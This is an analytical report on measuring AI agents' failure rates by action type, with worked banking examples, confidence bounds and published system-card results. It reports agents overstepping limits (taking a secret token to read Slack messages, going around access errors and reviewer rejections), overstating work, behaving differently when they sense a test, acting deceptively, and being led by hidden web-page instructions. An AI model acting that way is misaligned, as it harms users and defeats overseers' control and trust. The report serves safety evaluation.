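Some published safety tests are very small. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent passed all eight tasks that carried a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake. With no failures in eight trials, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 31%. The agent also passed all ten manual tests of whether it would refuse to make high-stakes decisions, such as those about housing or credit, from sensitive personal data. The upper bound there is 26%. The true rates may be far lower, but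 these tests are too small to show that.

A miss rate measured on a small sample is just as uncertain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 17% miss rate for a gate on its coding agent, based on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. That is about nine misses, with an exact 95% interval of 8% to 30%, so the gate's risk reduction factor could be from about 3 to 12. The second invented bank can let 20 wrong transfers through a month. If its agent proposes 100 wrong transfers in a month, the gate would let through 8 at the low end of that interval and 30 at the high end, which is over the limit. About 220 cases would narrow the interval to roughly five points on either side, but dangerous actions in real sessions are rare, and someone has to notice and label each one.

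A large number of trials can also be misleading if many of them repeat the same test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models using this kind of gate. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, wrote 72 scenarios with instructions hidden in web pages or other content, and ran each one ten times. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.42%. But an agent that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, so the next nine attempts add little information. In the extreme case where all ten runs of a scenario always have the same result, there are only 72 independent trials and the bound is 4.1%.

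The right figure is probably in between. To estimate how many independent attempts the runs are equivalent to, statisticians divide the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%. An operator with a fixed budget should usually add scenarios instead of repeats, though repeats still help find scenarios in which the agent fails only occasionally.

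OpenAI warns of a similar problem in its own capability tests. It calculates intervals by resampling repeated attempts at each problem, which can make the intervals too narrow, especially when a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing can't show that software is as reliable as aircraft need it to be. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

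Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a tester who started with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and has seen it run for t hours without failing, should conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, but very little evidence about whether the program will run for a million more.

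Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap, because testers find the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini report that after 40 failures and repairs in a command and control system, the total testing time was about 22 times the average time the program was expected to run before failing again. After 130, the ratio was about 70, so each improvement took more testing than the last. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

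Both papers also reject multiplying together the failure rates of several separately written programs, since an input that is hard for one is often hard for the others. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

The argument is weaker for most AI agents. The first invented bank's limit of one wrong transfer in 100,000 is strict, but far less strict than one in a billion. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. This exception applies to transfers. If a simulated transfer takes 30 seconds, a bank can run 300,000 of them on 100 copies of the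 agent in about 25 hours.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The main doubt then is whether the simulated environment and the program that grades the results are trustworthy. They also explain that the lowest failure rate anyone can show depends on the system and on the evidence someone can collect about it. They reject a common reading of their work, that this limit is a fixed number such as one in 10,000.

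### Evidence beyond clean trials

An operator usually has some prior evidence about its agent, which Bayesian statistics can combine with test results. If the bank has good reason to treat its experience with a similar agent as equal to 1,000 clean trials, it needs only 2,000 more to support a 0.1% limit. Littlewood and Strigini accept the method but doubt that prior evidence is often strong enough. In one of their examples, a tester needs a program to run for a million hours without failing but can test it for only a thousand. The tester must then believe before the test begins that the program will last a million hours. A developer's good record doesn't help much either. If its last n products met their targets and the bank knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five successes.

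Fault injection means causing rare conditions on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues make an agent's tools time out or return errors, and they also reorder data fields and change date formats. Suppose the bank's payment system times out once in 1,000 transfers, and the bank worries that the agent will then pay twice. Ordinary testing would need 300,000 transfers to include about 300 timeouts. If the bank instead forces a timeout in each of 300 tests and the agent handles them all correctly, it can conclude that the agent fails after at most 1% of timeouts. Timeouts then add at most 0.001 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

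The same reasoning applies to rare requests. The first bank saw three customers in crisis in 10,000 actions, so it would need about a million actions to see 300. Testers can write 300 such messages in a few weeks. This stress sampling takes far less work than any other way of testing strict limits on rare events, but it covers only problems that someone thought of. The calculation also depends on how common the condition is, so if an outage makes timeouts ten times as frequent, they add ten times as much to the failure rate.

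Operating history includes problems nobody anticipated, but it builds up slowly. At 20,000 transfers a month, the second bank would need 15 months to record 300,000. The first bank, at 80 a day, would need more than ten years. Customers don't have to bear the risk in the meantime if the agent only proposes transfers and a person sends them. The record is still only as good as the bank's ability to notice errors, since a wrong transfer that nobody reports counts as a success. A good record can also end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini mention that American telephone switches reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

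A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a structured argument, which states a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that link them. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that each assumption holds and, to be cautious, treating the system as certain to fail if it doesn't. Suppose the bank's tests support a failure rate of 0.1%, and the bank is 99% sure that the tests were realistic. The cautious estimate is

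0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

Ten times as many trials would reduce this estimate only to about 1.01%, because nearly all of it comes from doubt about whether the tests are realistic. The estimate assumes that an agent tested on unrealistic cases would get every transfer wrong, which is too pessimistic. But even if the agent got only 5% wrong, the estimate would be about 0.15%, still above the limit.

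A safety case can also divide a strict claim into two easier ones. The bank meets its 0.1% limit if the agent gets at most 1% of transfers wrong and the gate misses at most 10% of those. About 300 clean transfers would support the first figure, and stopping 29 out of 29 wrong transfers would support the second. The gate needs testing on mistakes the agent really makes, so this approach takes far fewer than 3,000 trials only if the bank already has a collection of them. Otherwise, an agent that errs once in 100 transfers has to attempt about 2,900 to make 29 mistakes.

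Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design systems so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance that never assumed safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safeguards had to provide any further reliability the system needed.

### Choosing a gate's threshold with a guarantee

The operator also needs data to set the gate's decision threshold. The rule that *CORA* uses for phone agents is a special case of conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove valid for a wide range of losses. With n labelled past cases and an accepted average loss of α, the operator picks the most lenient threshold at which

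(total loss in the n cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest loss that one case can cause. Adding B amounts to assuming that the next case will go as badly as possible. The average loss on a new case is then at most α, whatever the quality of the model that scores the cases. A poor model only forces the gate to stop more harmless actions.

The formula sets a minimum amount of data because B/(n + 1) must be at most α even if none of the past cases caused a loss. If each wrong transfer counts as a loss of 1, a 0.1% limit requires at least 999 labelled transfers. The bank could also measure losses in dollars. Its budget of $10,000 for 20,000 transfers allows an average loss of 50 cents per transfer, so if it caps transfers at $5,000, it needs at least 9,999 labelled transfers. Without a cap, losses have no maximum to use as B, so the formula gives no guarantee.

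The guarantee is weaker than the rule of three, so 999 transfers are enough here instead of 3,000. It holds on average over all the sets of past cases the bank might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) examines a stronger guarantee, which holds with a chosen probability and limits errors as a share of the outputs that the gate lets through, not of all proposed actions. The number of outputs needed then depends heavily on the statistical bound. One bound used in the paper adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of outputs tested and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With δ at 5%, a 0.1% limit would take about 1.8 million error-free outputs under this bound, compared with 3,000 under the exact formula.

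### Why each action type needs its own calibration

If the bank calibrates one threshold on all its actions, harmless chat replies can again hide failures in transfers. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied this problem within single tool calls, where an attacker's text might be harmless in the body of an email but do a lot of harm in the payee field. Fields that set the target of an action made up about 12% of all fields in their tests, so a 1% limit on failures across all fields could allow about 8% of target fields to be wrong. In one set of attacks, a single threshold with a 10% limit kept the overall failure rate to 2.9% but let through every target field the attacker had changed.

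A single threshold can protect a rare type of action only if the operator shrinks the overall limit in proportion to that type's share of all actions. Transfers are about 2% of the second bank's actions, so a 0.1% limit on transfers would require an overall limit of 0.002%. The bank would have to label at least 50,000 actions, of which only about 1,000 would be transfers, and the gate would stop many harmless chat replies. With a separate threshold for transfers, the bank would need to label only the 1,000 or so transfers.

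Dividing actions too finely can leave too few examples to test each limit. Rahman and colleagues had 145 to 531 examples of target fields for each model, enough for a 1% limit, but at most 22 examples of passwords and other credentials at a time. Because they had to pool credentials with other high-risk fields, the guarantee covers the pool, not credentials alone. All six models together produced about 91 credential examples, which could support a limit of about 3%, consistent with the rule of three. A bank that gave crisis replies their own threshold would probably also run short of examples.

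With separate thresholds, the gate also blocked or changed more harmless fields, 30.6% compared with 16.4% for a single threshold. The detector was crude and the models, such as GPT-4o, are old, so a current system might do better.

Conformal risk control can break down for three reasons:

- **The new cases differ from the old ones.** The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case could equally well have been any of the past ones. Attackers have every reason to make this false. When Rahman and colleagues hid the attacker's exact wording from the detector, a fixed threshold broke its 2% limit. Fields that an attacker had changed and the gate had let through made up 4.8% of all target fields on average and 60% at worst. Recalibrating on the new attacks restored the limit, but the gate then interfered with 84% of harmless fields.
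- **A stricter threshold can do more harm.** The proof also assumes that being more cautious never increases the loss. This is reasonable for transfers but not for a customer in crisis, who may be worse off waiting for a reviewer. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the loss can then come close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such cases, although in one of its results the margin of error grows as the group in question gets rarer.
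- **The model changes.** As *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) spells out, the guarantee treats any trained model involved as fixed. An update to the model that scores transfers means that the bank has to collect new scores and choose the threshold again.

### When the test differs from the real work

More trials can't correct an error that affects every trial, and graders are a common source of such errors. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, but added that many of the apparent failures were mistakes in the evaluation. Missing real failures is more dangerous than reporting false ones. If a grader misses half of all failures, n trials with no recorded failures support a bound of only 6/n on the failure rate. A grader that doesn't check dates will miss every payment sent on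 the wrong day, however many transfers it grades.

Test cases can also be too easy. On OpenAI's standard set of questions about self-harm, the agent gave no unsafe answers. On a harder set modelled on real conversations, about 9% of answers were unsafe when the user expressed an intention to self-harm and about 5% when the user asked for instructions. Neither figure is the failure rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately made the harder set difficult. Similarly, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Anthropic's gate on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a miss rate much higher than 17%, partly because the gate did not check some file edits.

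A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would with a customer. If the bank's agent recognises nine tests out of ten and never makes a mistake in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean trials show how it treats customers, so the trials support a limit of 1% instead of 0.1%. Clearly fake names and account numbers make tests easier to recognise. The best protection is to have the agent propose transfers for real customers while staff decide whether to send them, because the model then has no difference to detect.

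After a model update, it is unclear how much of the old evidence still counts. Littlewood and Strigini take the strict view that confidence in repaired safety-critical software has to come from a long run without failures after the repair, because a repair can introduce a new fault and there is no upper limit on how much worse that fault could be. An update to a language model changes far more than a typical repair. The second bank would need 15 months to record 300,000 transfers, and it may well replace the model several times before then.

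The bank can still use some of the old evidence, though. A cap in ordinary code works the same way after the update, so the evidence for it still holds. The bank can also give the new model the same 3,000 test requests, let a program compare its transfers with the old model's, and ask staff to check only those that differ, which takes a few hours. The test requests are weaker evidence if developers have adjusted the agent until it passes them, so the bank should regularly add new ones that the developers haven't seen.

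### Proportionate evaluation

Evaluation is proportionate if stricter failure limits come with more trials, more retesting, more realistic cases and testers who are more independent. The rule of three gives the number of trials. The other requirements follow from the safety-case calculation, which adds doubt about the tests to the failure rate they support.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a set of test cases is unrealistic enough to hide an extra 5 percentage points of failures. That adds 0.5 points to the expected failure rate, which the bank can accept for chat replies, where the limit is 2%, but not for transfers, where it is 0.1%. The same applies if the doubt is about whether testers share the developers' blind spots. If each update has a 5% chance of raising the failure rate by 5 points, skipping a retest adds 0.25 points to the expected rate, which is an eighth of the limit for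 chat and two and a half times the limit for transfers.

| | Chat replies | Transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure limit | 2% | 0.1% |
| Trials if none fails | 150 | 3,000 |
| Test cases | Past questions from customers | Real requests, with staff sending the money, plus forced faults |
| Testers | The team that built the agent | People outside the team, using cases it has not seen |
| Retesting | A sample after each major update | The full test after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools |

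Chat replies that supply information for a transfer belong in the right-hand column.

Recent frameworks support parts of this. Raza and colleagues include proportionality among their six principles, which means evaluating a model more deeply as its capability and risk rise. They also require a confidence interval for every score and limit a system's grade for human oversight if it asks for confirmation in fewer than 80% of the cases where it should. But that cut-off is the same for sending a newsletter and transferring $9,000. They calculate their intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test results, and this doesn't work for a test with no failures. Resampling eight passes always gives eight passes, so the interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 0% when the exact upper bound is 31%. Rahman and colleagues come closer to a rule for each type, since their method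 cannot certify any limit below 1/(n + 1).

Governments have started to examine how much test results depend on the tester. In a joint evaluation of data leaks by agents, Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart agreed on the grading criteria and the agents' main features, then each built its own test environment to see whether the difference would affect the findings (Singapore AISI, 2026). A bank could do the same on a small scale by asking two teams to write separate tests for transfers.

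The cost of a test depends on the limit and on how hard each case is to grade. A program can check a simulated transfer against the correct payee, amount and date at almost no cost. If a person has to spend two minutes on each case, 3,000 cases take 100 hours and 300,000 take 10,000 hours. Crisis replies have a strict limit and are expensive to grade, because judging them takes clinical training. A bank that can afford to have clinicians grade only 300 conversations can support a limit of 1% at best. For a stricter limit, it has to rely on other safeguards, such as having a person take over the conversation.

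A bank can start allowing transfers with less evidence if it limits the harm each failure can do. If the second bank first caps transfers so that a wrong one costs $25 on average instead of $500, the same harm budget allows a failure rate of 2%, and 150 clean trials are enough to begin. It can then raise the cap as the agent's record grows. Results from smaller transfers are evidence about larger ones only if the agent handles both the same way, so the bank should test for that before each increase.

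## Measured failure rates by type of action

Published tests that report results by type of action show large differences in failure rates within a single model. In one set of workplace tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of about 4% and took destructive actions at a rate of 0.0%. Developers usually make such tests deliberately hard, so the results are more useful for comparing actions and models than for predicting how often an agent will fail in ordinary use.

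### Wrong charges and refunds

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web and reading files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to a simulated passenger and can change bookings or issue refunds. Every model attempted every task five times, because a single success can be luck.

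Another model, GPT-4o, then read the records of the airline conversations. It looked for four kinds of violation: changing a booking without authorisation, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks, and giving in to a passenger who wanted an exception to the airline's policy. Rabanser and colleagues measure frequency and severity separately. Frequency is the share of tasks with a violation, and severity is the average weight of the worst error in those tasks, from 0.25 to 1. The product of the two is the risk:

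risk = share of tasks with a violation × average severity in those tasks

An operator needs to know the violation rate and the average severity as well as their product, the risk. An agent that commits one violation of the highest severity in 100 tasks has a risk of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. An agent that commits four violations of the lowest severity in 100 tasks has the same risk, 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, but a bank might accept the second agent and reject the first. Average severity can also be misleading on its own. Suppose an agent commits ten mild violations and one severe one in 1,000 tasks, for an average severity of 0.32. If an update removes all the mild ones, the average rises to 1, even though the agent is now safer.

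Rabanser and colleagues also calculate an overall reliability score from an agent's consistency, its robustness to changed conditions, and how well it predicts its own failures. They leave safety out of that average because good scores elsewhere could hide a rare catastrophe. Instead, they treat safety as a hard constraint that any decline violates, however much consistency improves. A bank that sets a separate safety limit for transfers applies the same reasoning, since a good average across all actions could hide a rare harmful transfer.

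Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models in the airline test. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of calculating transaction amounts exactly. Severe violations were rare, and the most recent models had the fewest violations overall.

These results are violations per test run, not per charge or refund. Many airline requests involve money, so the agent may have had more chances to get an amount wrong than to make other mistakes. To compare these results with its failure limit, a bank would need to know how many charges and refunds the agent attempted and how far off the wrong ones were.

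The severity weights are also fairly lenient. GPT-4o scored each error from 0 to 10, under instructions in which 6 to 8 meant "high", with the exposure of personal data as an example. But the average severity calculation counts any score up to 8 as medium or lower, so exposing a passenger's personal data would usually get half the weight of destroying a database.

The airline test is small. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the benchmark's original 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. That gives 130 runs per model, too few to rule out a failure rate of 2.3% even if the runs were independent and none had a violation. Dropping the faulty tasks improved almost all the models' safety scores, so errors in the benchmark had caused some of the apparently unsafe behaviour. GPT-4o may also have wrongly flagged some of the remaining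 violations and missed others.

### Accuracy improved faster than reliability

Over about two years of releases, the models became steadily more accurate. Their overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. One reason is that the models often succeeded at a task in one run and failed it in the next. Rabanser and colleagues score this consistency for each task as

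(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give only 0.36.

Consistency affects how an operator can control failures. Suppose two agents each get 10% of an airline's refunds wrong. One always fails on group bookings, which make up a tenth of the refunds, so the airline can send those to a person and let the agent handle the rest. The other fails on a random tenth, so the airline can't isolate its errors by booking type. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a task in more ways.

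The airline could instead have a person review a refund whenever the agent is unsure. Rabanser and colleagues asked each model how confident it was after it finished a task. On the airline tasks, every model was severely overconfident. For most of them, the confidence scores separated successes from failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With most of these models, a review rule based on stated confidence would have stopped correct and incorrect refunds about equally often.

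The models handled timeouts and other tool faults well, but several did worse when someone reworded the request, especially on GAIA. A bank that tests its agent only with neatly written requests could underestimate the failure rate with real customers, who make typos and leave things out.

### Asking before acting, in 2025

In its July 2025 tests, OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT agent asked the user for confirmation when it should have, and reported the results for the most consequential actions separately.

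| Action | Agent asked first |
|---|---|
| All actions that need confirmation | 91.0% |
| Sending high-stakes messages | 99.9% |
| Making payments | 100.0% |
| Changing permissions, such as who can edit a document | 100.0% |

Even allowing for the grading errors that make the 91% too low, the agent was most dependable where an unapproved action would do the most harm, which is what an operator with separate limits would want. Someone who saw only the 91% might have barred the agent from payment pages.

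Small differences between such figures mean little. OpenAI (2025) reported in May that the new o3 version of its Operator agent asked for confirmation 94% of the time overall and before every financial transaction in the test. In the July results, the same version asked 92.1% of the time overall. A different test, different grading or chance could explain the drop.

OpenAI gives no sample sizes for the confirmation results. If each case was scored pass or fail, the 99.9% for messages must come from at least 667 cases, because one failure in a smaller sample would round to 99.8% or less. The 100.0% for payments could come from a sample of any size. OpenAI also doesn't state the lowest confirmation rate it would have accepted for any of these actions.

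ChatGPT agent was supposed to refuse some payments even if the user approved them. In testing, it refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator and 92% for the original version. Asking for confirmation does not make up for missed refusals, because a customer who requested a forbidden transfer will confirm it.

The newer agent ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages in 95% of visual-browser tests, compared with 89% for the o3 version. But it resisted 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak private data, down from 75%. An average of such results could have shown progress even though the agent got worse at refusing transfers.

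### GPT-6 Astra with and without a confirmation policy

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a more detailed breakdown. OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic workplace software, including email, web browsing and sales applications. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files or accounts, and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without its default confirmation policy, written instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask the user.

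| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
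| Disrupted service | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restriction | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Without the policy, GPT-6 Astra's overall failure rate is half its rate for unauthorised transactions. If every row covered the same tasks, the overall rate could not be lower than the rate for one kind of failure, so each row must have its own set of tasks or opportunities. The rows are therefore closer to failure rates by action type than the airline counts are.

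OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists "data loss" among the problems that GPT-6 Astra causes less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The detailed results have no category with that name, and the closest is destructive action. Without the policy, its rate was 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra. With the policy, it was 0.0% for both models.

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was far more likely to make an unauthorised transaction than to send data to the wrong place. With the policy in place, unauthorised transactions were less common than misdirected data. Because the policy changes which action looks most dangerous, a bank deciding where to put its gates should use failure rates measured with its other safeguards in place.

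The policy also reduced unauthorised transactions less for the better model, by about a third for GPT-6 Astra compared with about four fifths for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not reduce the rate at which GPT-6 Astra sent data to the wrong place. Two of GPT-6 Astra's rates rose slightly, which may be chance, but it is hard to tell because OpenAI does not state the number of tasks. The policy consists of instructions to the model, so it works only when the model identifies an action as needing approval. An operator that wants fewer than 4.3% of such tasks to end in an unauthorised transaction probably needs a gate outside the model.

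OpenAI designed its tasks to cause mistakes, so the 4.3% failure rate is a poor forecast for the second invented bank, where it would mean 860 wrong transfers a month against a limit of 20. If GPT-6 Astra failed on 4.3% of transfers as tricky as OpenAI's tasks and never failed on the others, the bank would meet its 0.1% limit as long as tricky transfers made up no more than 2.3% of the total, or about 465 a month. To use the published rate, the bank would have to know how often its own customers' requests are that confusing. It would also have to count errors that may not qualify as unauthorised, such as a transfer that the customer approved but that goes to the wrong account.

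Comparisons across developers are less reliable. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos attempted destructive behaviour in 0.3% of cases in the card's section on production use. Anthropic and OpenAI used different tasks, and Anthropic's figure covers attempts instead of outcomes, so it does not show that Claude Mythos is more destructive than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes newer models in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026).

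### One model, several failure rates

GPT-6 Astra's failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. To estimate how it would behave in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. It had GPT-6 Astra replace the final turn of each conversation, using simulated tools, and a monitor graded the result on OpenAI's scale from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) at grade 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grade 3 means behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one of the flagged tasks, GPT-6 Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

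Another 13.62% of tasks had grade 1 or 2 flags for failures such as overstating how well the work had gone. Mild failures were therefore more than 200 times as common as serious ones. This model would pass a 0.1% limit on serious failures but not the same limit on all failures. Flags for searching for login credentials became more frequent even as the total fell.

These rates are useful because the tasks resemble real work, but they apply to whole coding tasks, so an operator could not use 0.063% as the failure rate for deletions, which might be only a small share of the actions. The monitor could also miss failures. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness that the task might be a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, GPT-6 Astra still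 had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The wording of a restriction matters too. In one test, an automated reviewer rejected a command and told the model not to try anything similar. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the rejection, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 5% of runs. In another test, the obstacle was a software warning, such as an access error. GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in 64%. The two tests use different tasks, and the second mostly involves low stakes. They still suggest that a bank's gate should return a clear refusal with a reason when it blocks a transfer, because an agent may treat a bare error code as a technical problem to solve.

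OpenAI's card reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar effect in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. The institute also found that the model often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). A test that only checks whether an agent asks would count those cases as successes, so a payment gate has to check that a person answered.

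The same action can become riskier later in a session. In September 2026, OpenAI launched agents called dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra and keep working in the background across a user's email and other accounts. OpenAI gave dots sequences of related tasks in which the limits of their authority changed, often without the user saying so. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of samples with ten. No violations were severe.

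If every task carried the same independent risk, lengthening the sequence from seven tasks to twelve would raise the failure rate from 8.6% to only about 14%. The larger observed increase could mean that agents lose track of what they are authorised to do as tasks accumulate, though chance might explain part of it. A bank that tests transfers only at the start of a conversation could miss this. It should also test transfers that follow a long exchange about other matters, or have the agent start each transfer with a fresh record of what the customer has authorised.

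### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

An agent that can describe the danger of an action may take the action anyway. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared language models' knowledge of risks with their actions. They ran agents on simulated tasks, kept 328 runs in which an agent did something risky, and turned each run into three tests.

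In the knowledge test, the model read a short description of the run and had to say whether it was risky. For example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they are important. In the identification test, the model judged the full record of the run, including the user's request and the results of each tool. In the execution test, the model took over as the agent just before the risky step and passed only if an automated evaluator gave its next actions the highest safety score.

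| Test | Average pass rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the risk in a short description | Above 98% | Above 98% for every model |
| Recognise the risk in the full record | 78.2% | 60.3% to 88.4% |
| Avoid the risk when acting | 13.3% | 4.8% to 25.6% |

The gap between the first and last rows is probably smaller than it looks. Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The execution test used situations in which agents had already failed, and its pass mark was strict, so the 87% doesn't measure how often these agents would act dangerously in ordinary use. The models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old, and the latest is DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025. The more capable of these models had just as large a gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that later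 training has improved how agents act.

The study is still a reason not to let an agent decide which of its own actions need checking. Suppose the second bank's agent proposes 100 wrong transfers a month, and only the transfers it labels risky go to the gate. If it labels 78% of the wrong ones risky, 22 go out unchecked, which exceeds the bank's limit of 20 even if the gate makes no mistakes. A rule in ordinary code that sends every transfer to the gate avoids this problem, and is easy to implement because transfers are easy to identify.

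Tang and colleagues found that a separate check on an agent's actions helps even when the same model performs it. This is relevant to actions that code cannot classify, such as sending an email that might reveal something confidential, where letting the agent classify its own actions is more tempting. In their test, a second copy of the model criticised each proposed action using a short description of the situation instead of the full record. GPT-4o avoided the risk in 9.1% of cases when it simply did the task, 53.6% when its instructions included safety guidance, and 72.3% with the separate check. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rates were 4.9%, 16.5% and 45.4%.

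A model therefore seems to judge an action better when it isn't also trying to finish the task. The checker is still not independent, because the short description may repeat the agent's misunderstanding of the request. Since all the cases were risky, these pass rates also don't show how many harmless actions the checker would stop.

A bank that wants an agent to classify its own actions should test it on complete sequences of actions that mix harmless ones with dangerous ones. A quiz about which actions are dangerous would reveal little, because nearly every model passes it.

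### Results without acceptance limits

Failure rates differ by action, but published results rarely include a maximum acceptable rate. OpenAI gives no such limit for its confirmation tests of ChatGPT agent or its workplace tests of GPT-6 Astra. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into real use. They say these requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy, because an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working on its own. They do not propose a figure for any type of action.

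Readers can't tell whether a failure rate was acceptable without a stated maximum. ChatGPT agent failed to refuse 11% of high-stakes financial tasks, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI may have considered 11% acceptable or relied on other safeguards, such as pausing the agent when the user stopped watching a banking site. GPT-6 Astra's 6.8% rate of unauthorised transactions is much lower than an older model's 38.0%, but it would still be far too high for a bank.

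OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, it lists thresholds for four biology tests. One is 31% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, on which the model scored 50.6%. The model exceeded only two of the four thresholds, but OpenAI still applied the safeguards for high biological capability. Published thresholds can therefore inform a decision without making it automatic, and failure limits could be used the same way.

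OpenAI also rejects models for how they act. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*, reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release after the model acted deceptively and without permission in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within scope, respecting authorisation and reporting its actions accurately. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, also cites the model's failure to stay within the scope of its tasks. A bank using such a standard would need to know what it means for each type of action, since the same lapse in scope could produce an unwanted email or an unwanted payment.

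Developers have some good reasons not to publish a single failure limit for each action. They don't know how many transfers a customer will make or how much each mistake will cost. A limit also depends on the test, and a developer could meet it by making the tasks easier. Outsiders would therefore need to know how hard the tasks are. The developer would also have to set the limit before seeing the results, or it could always choose one just above the measured rate.

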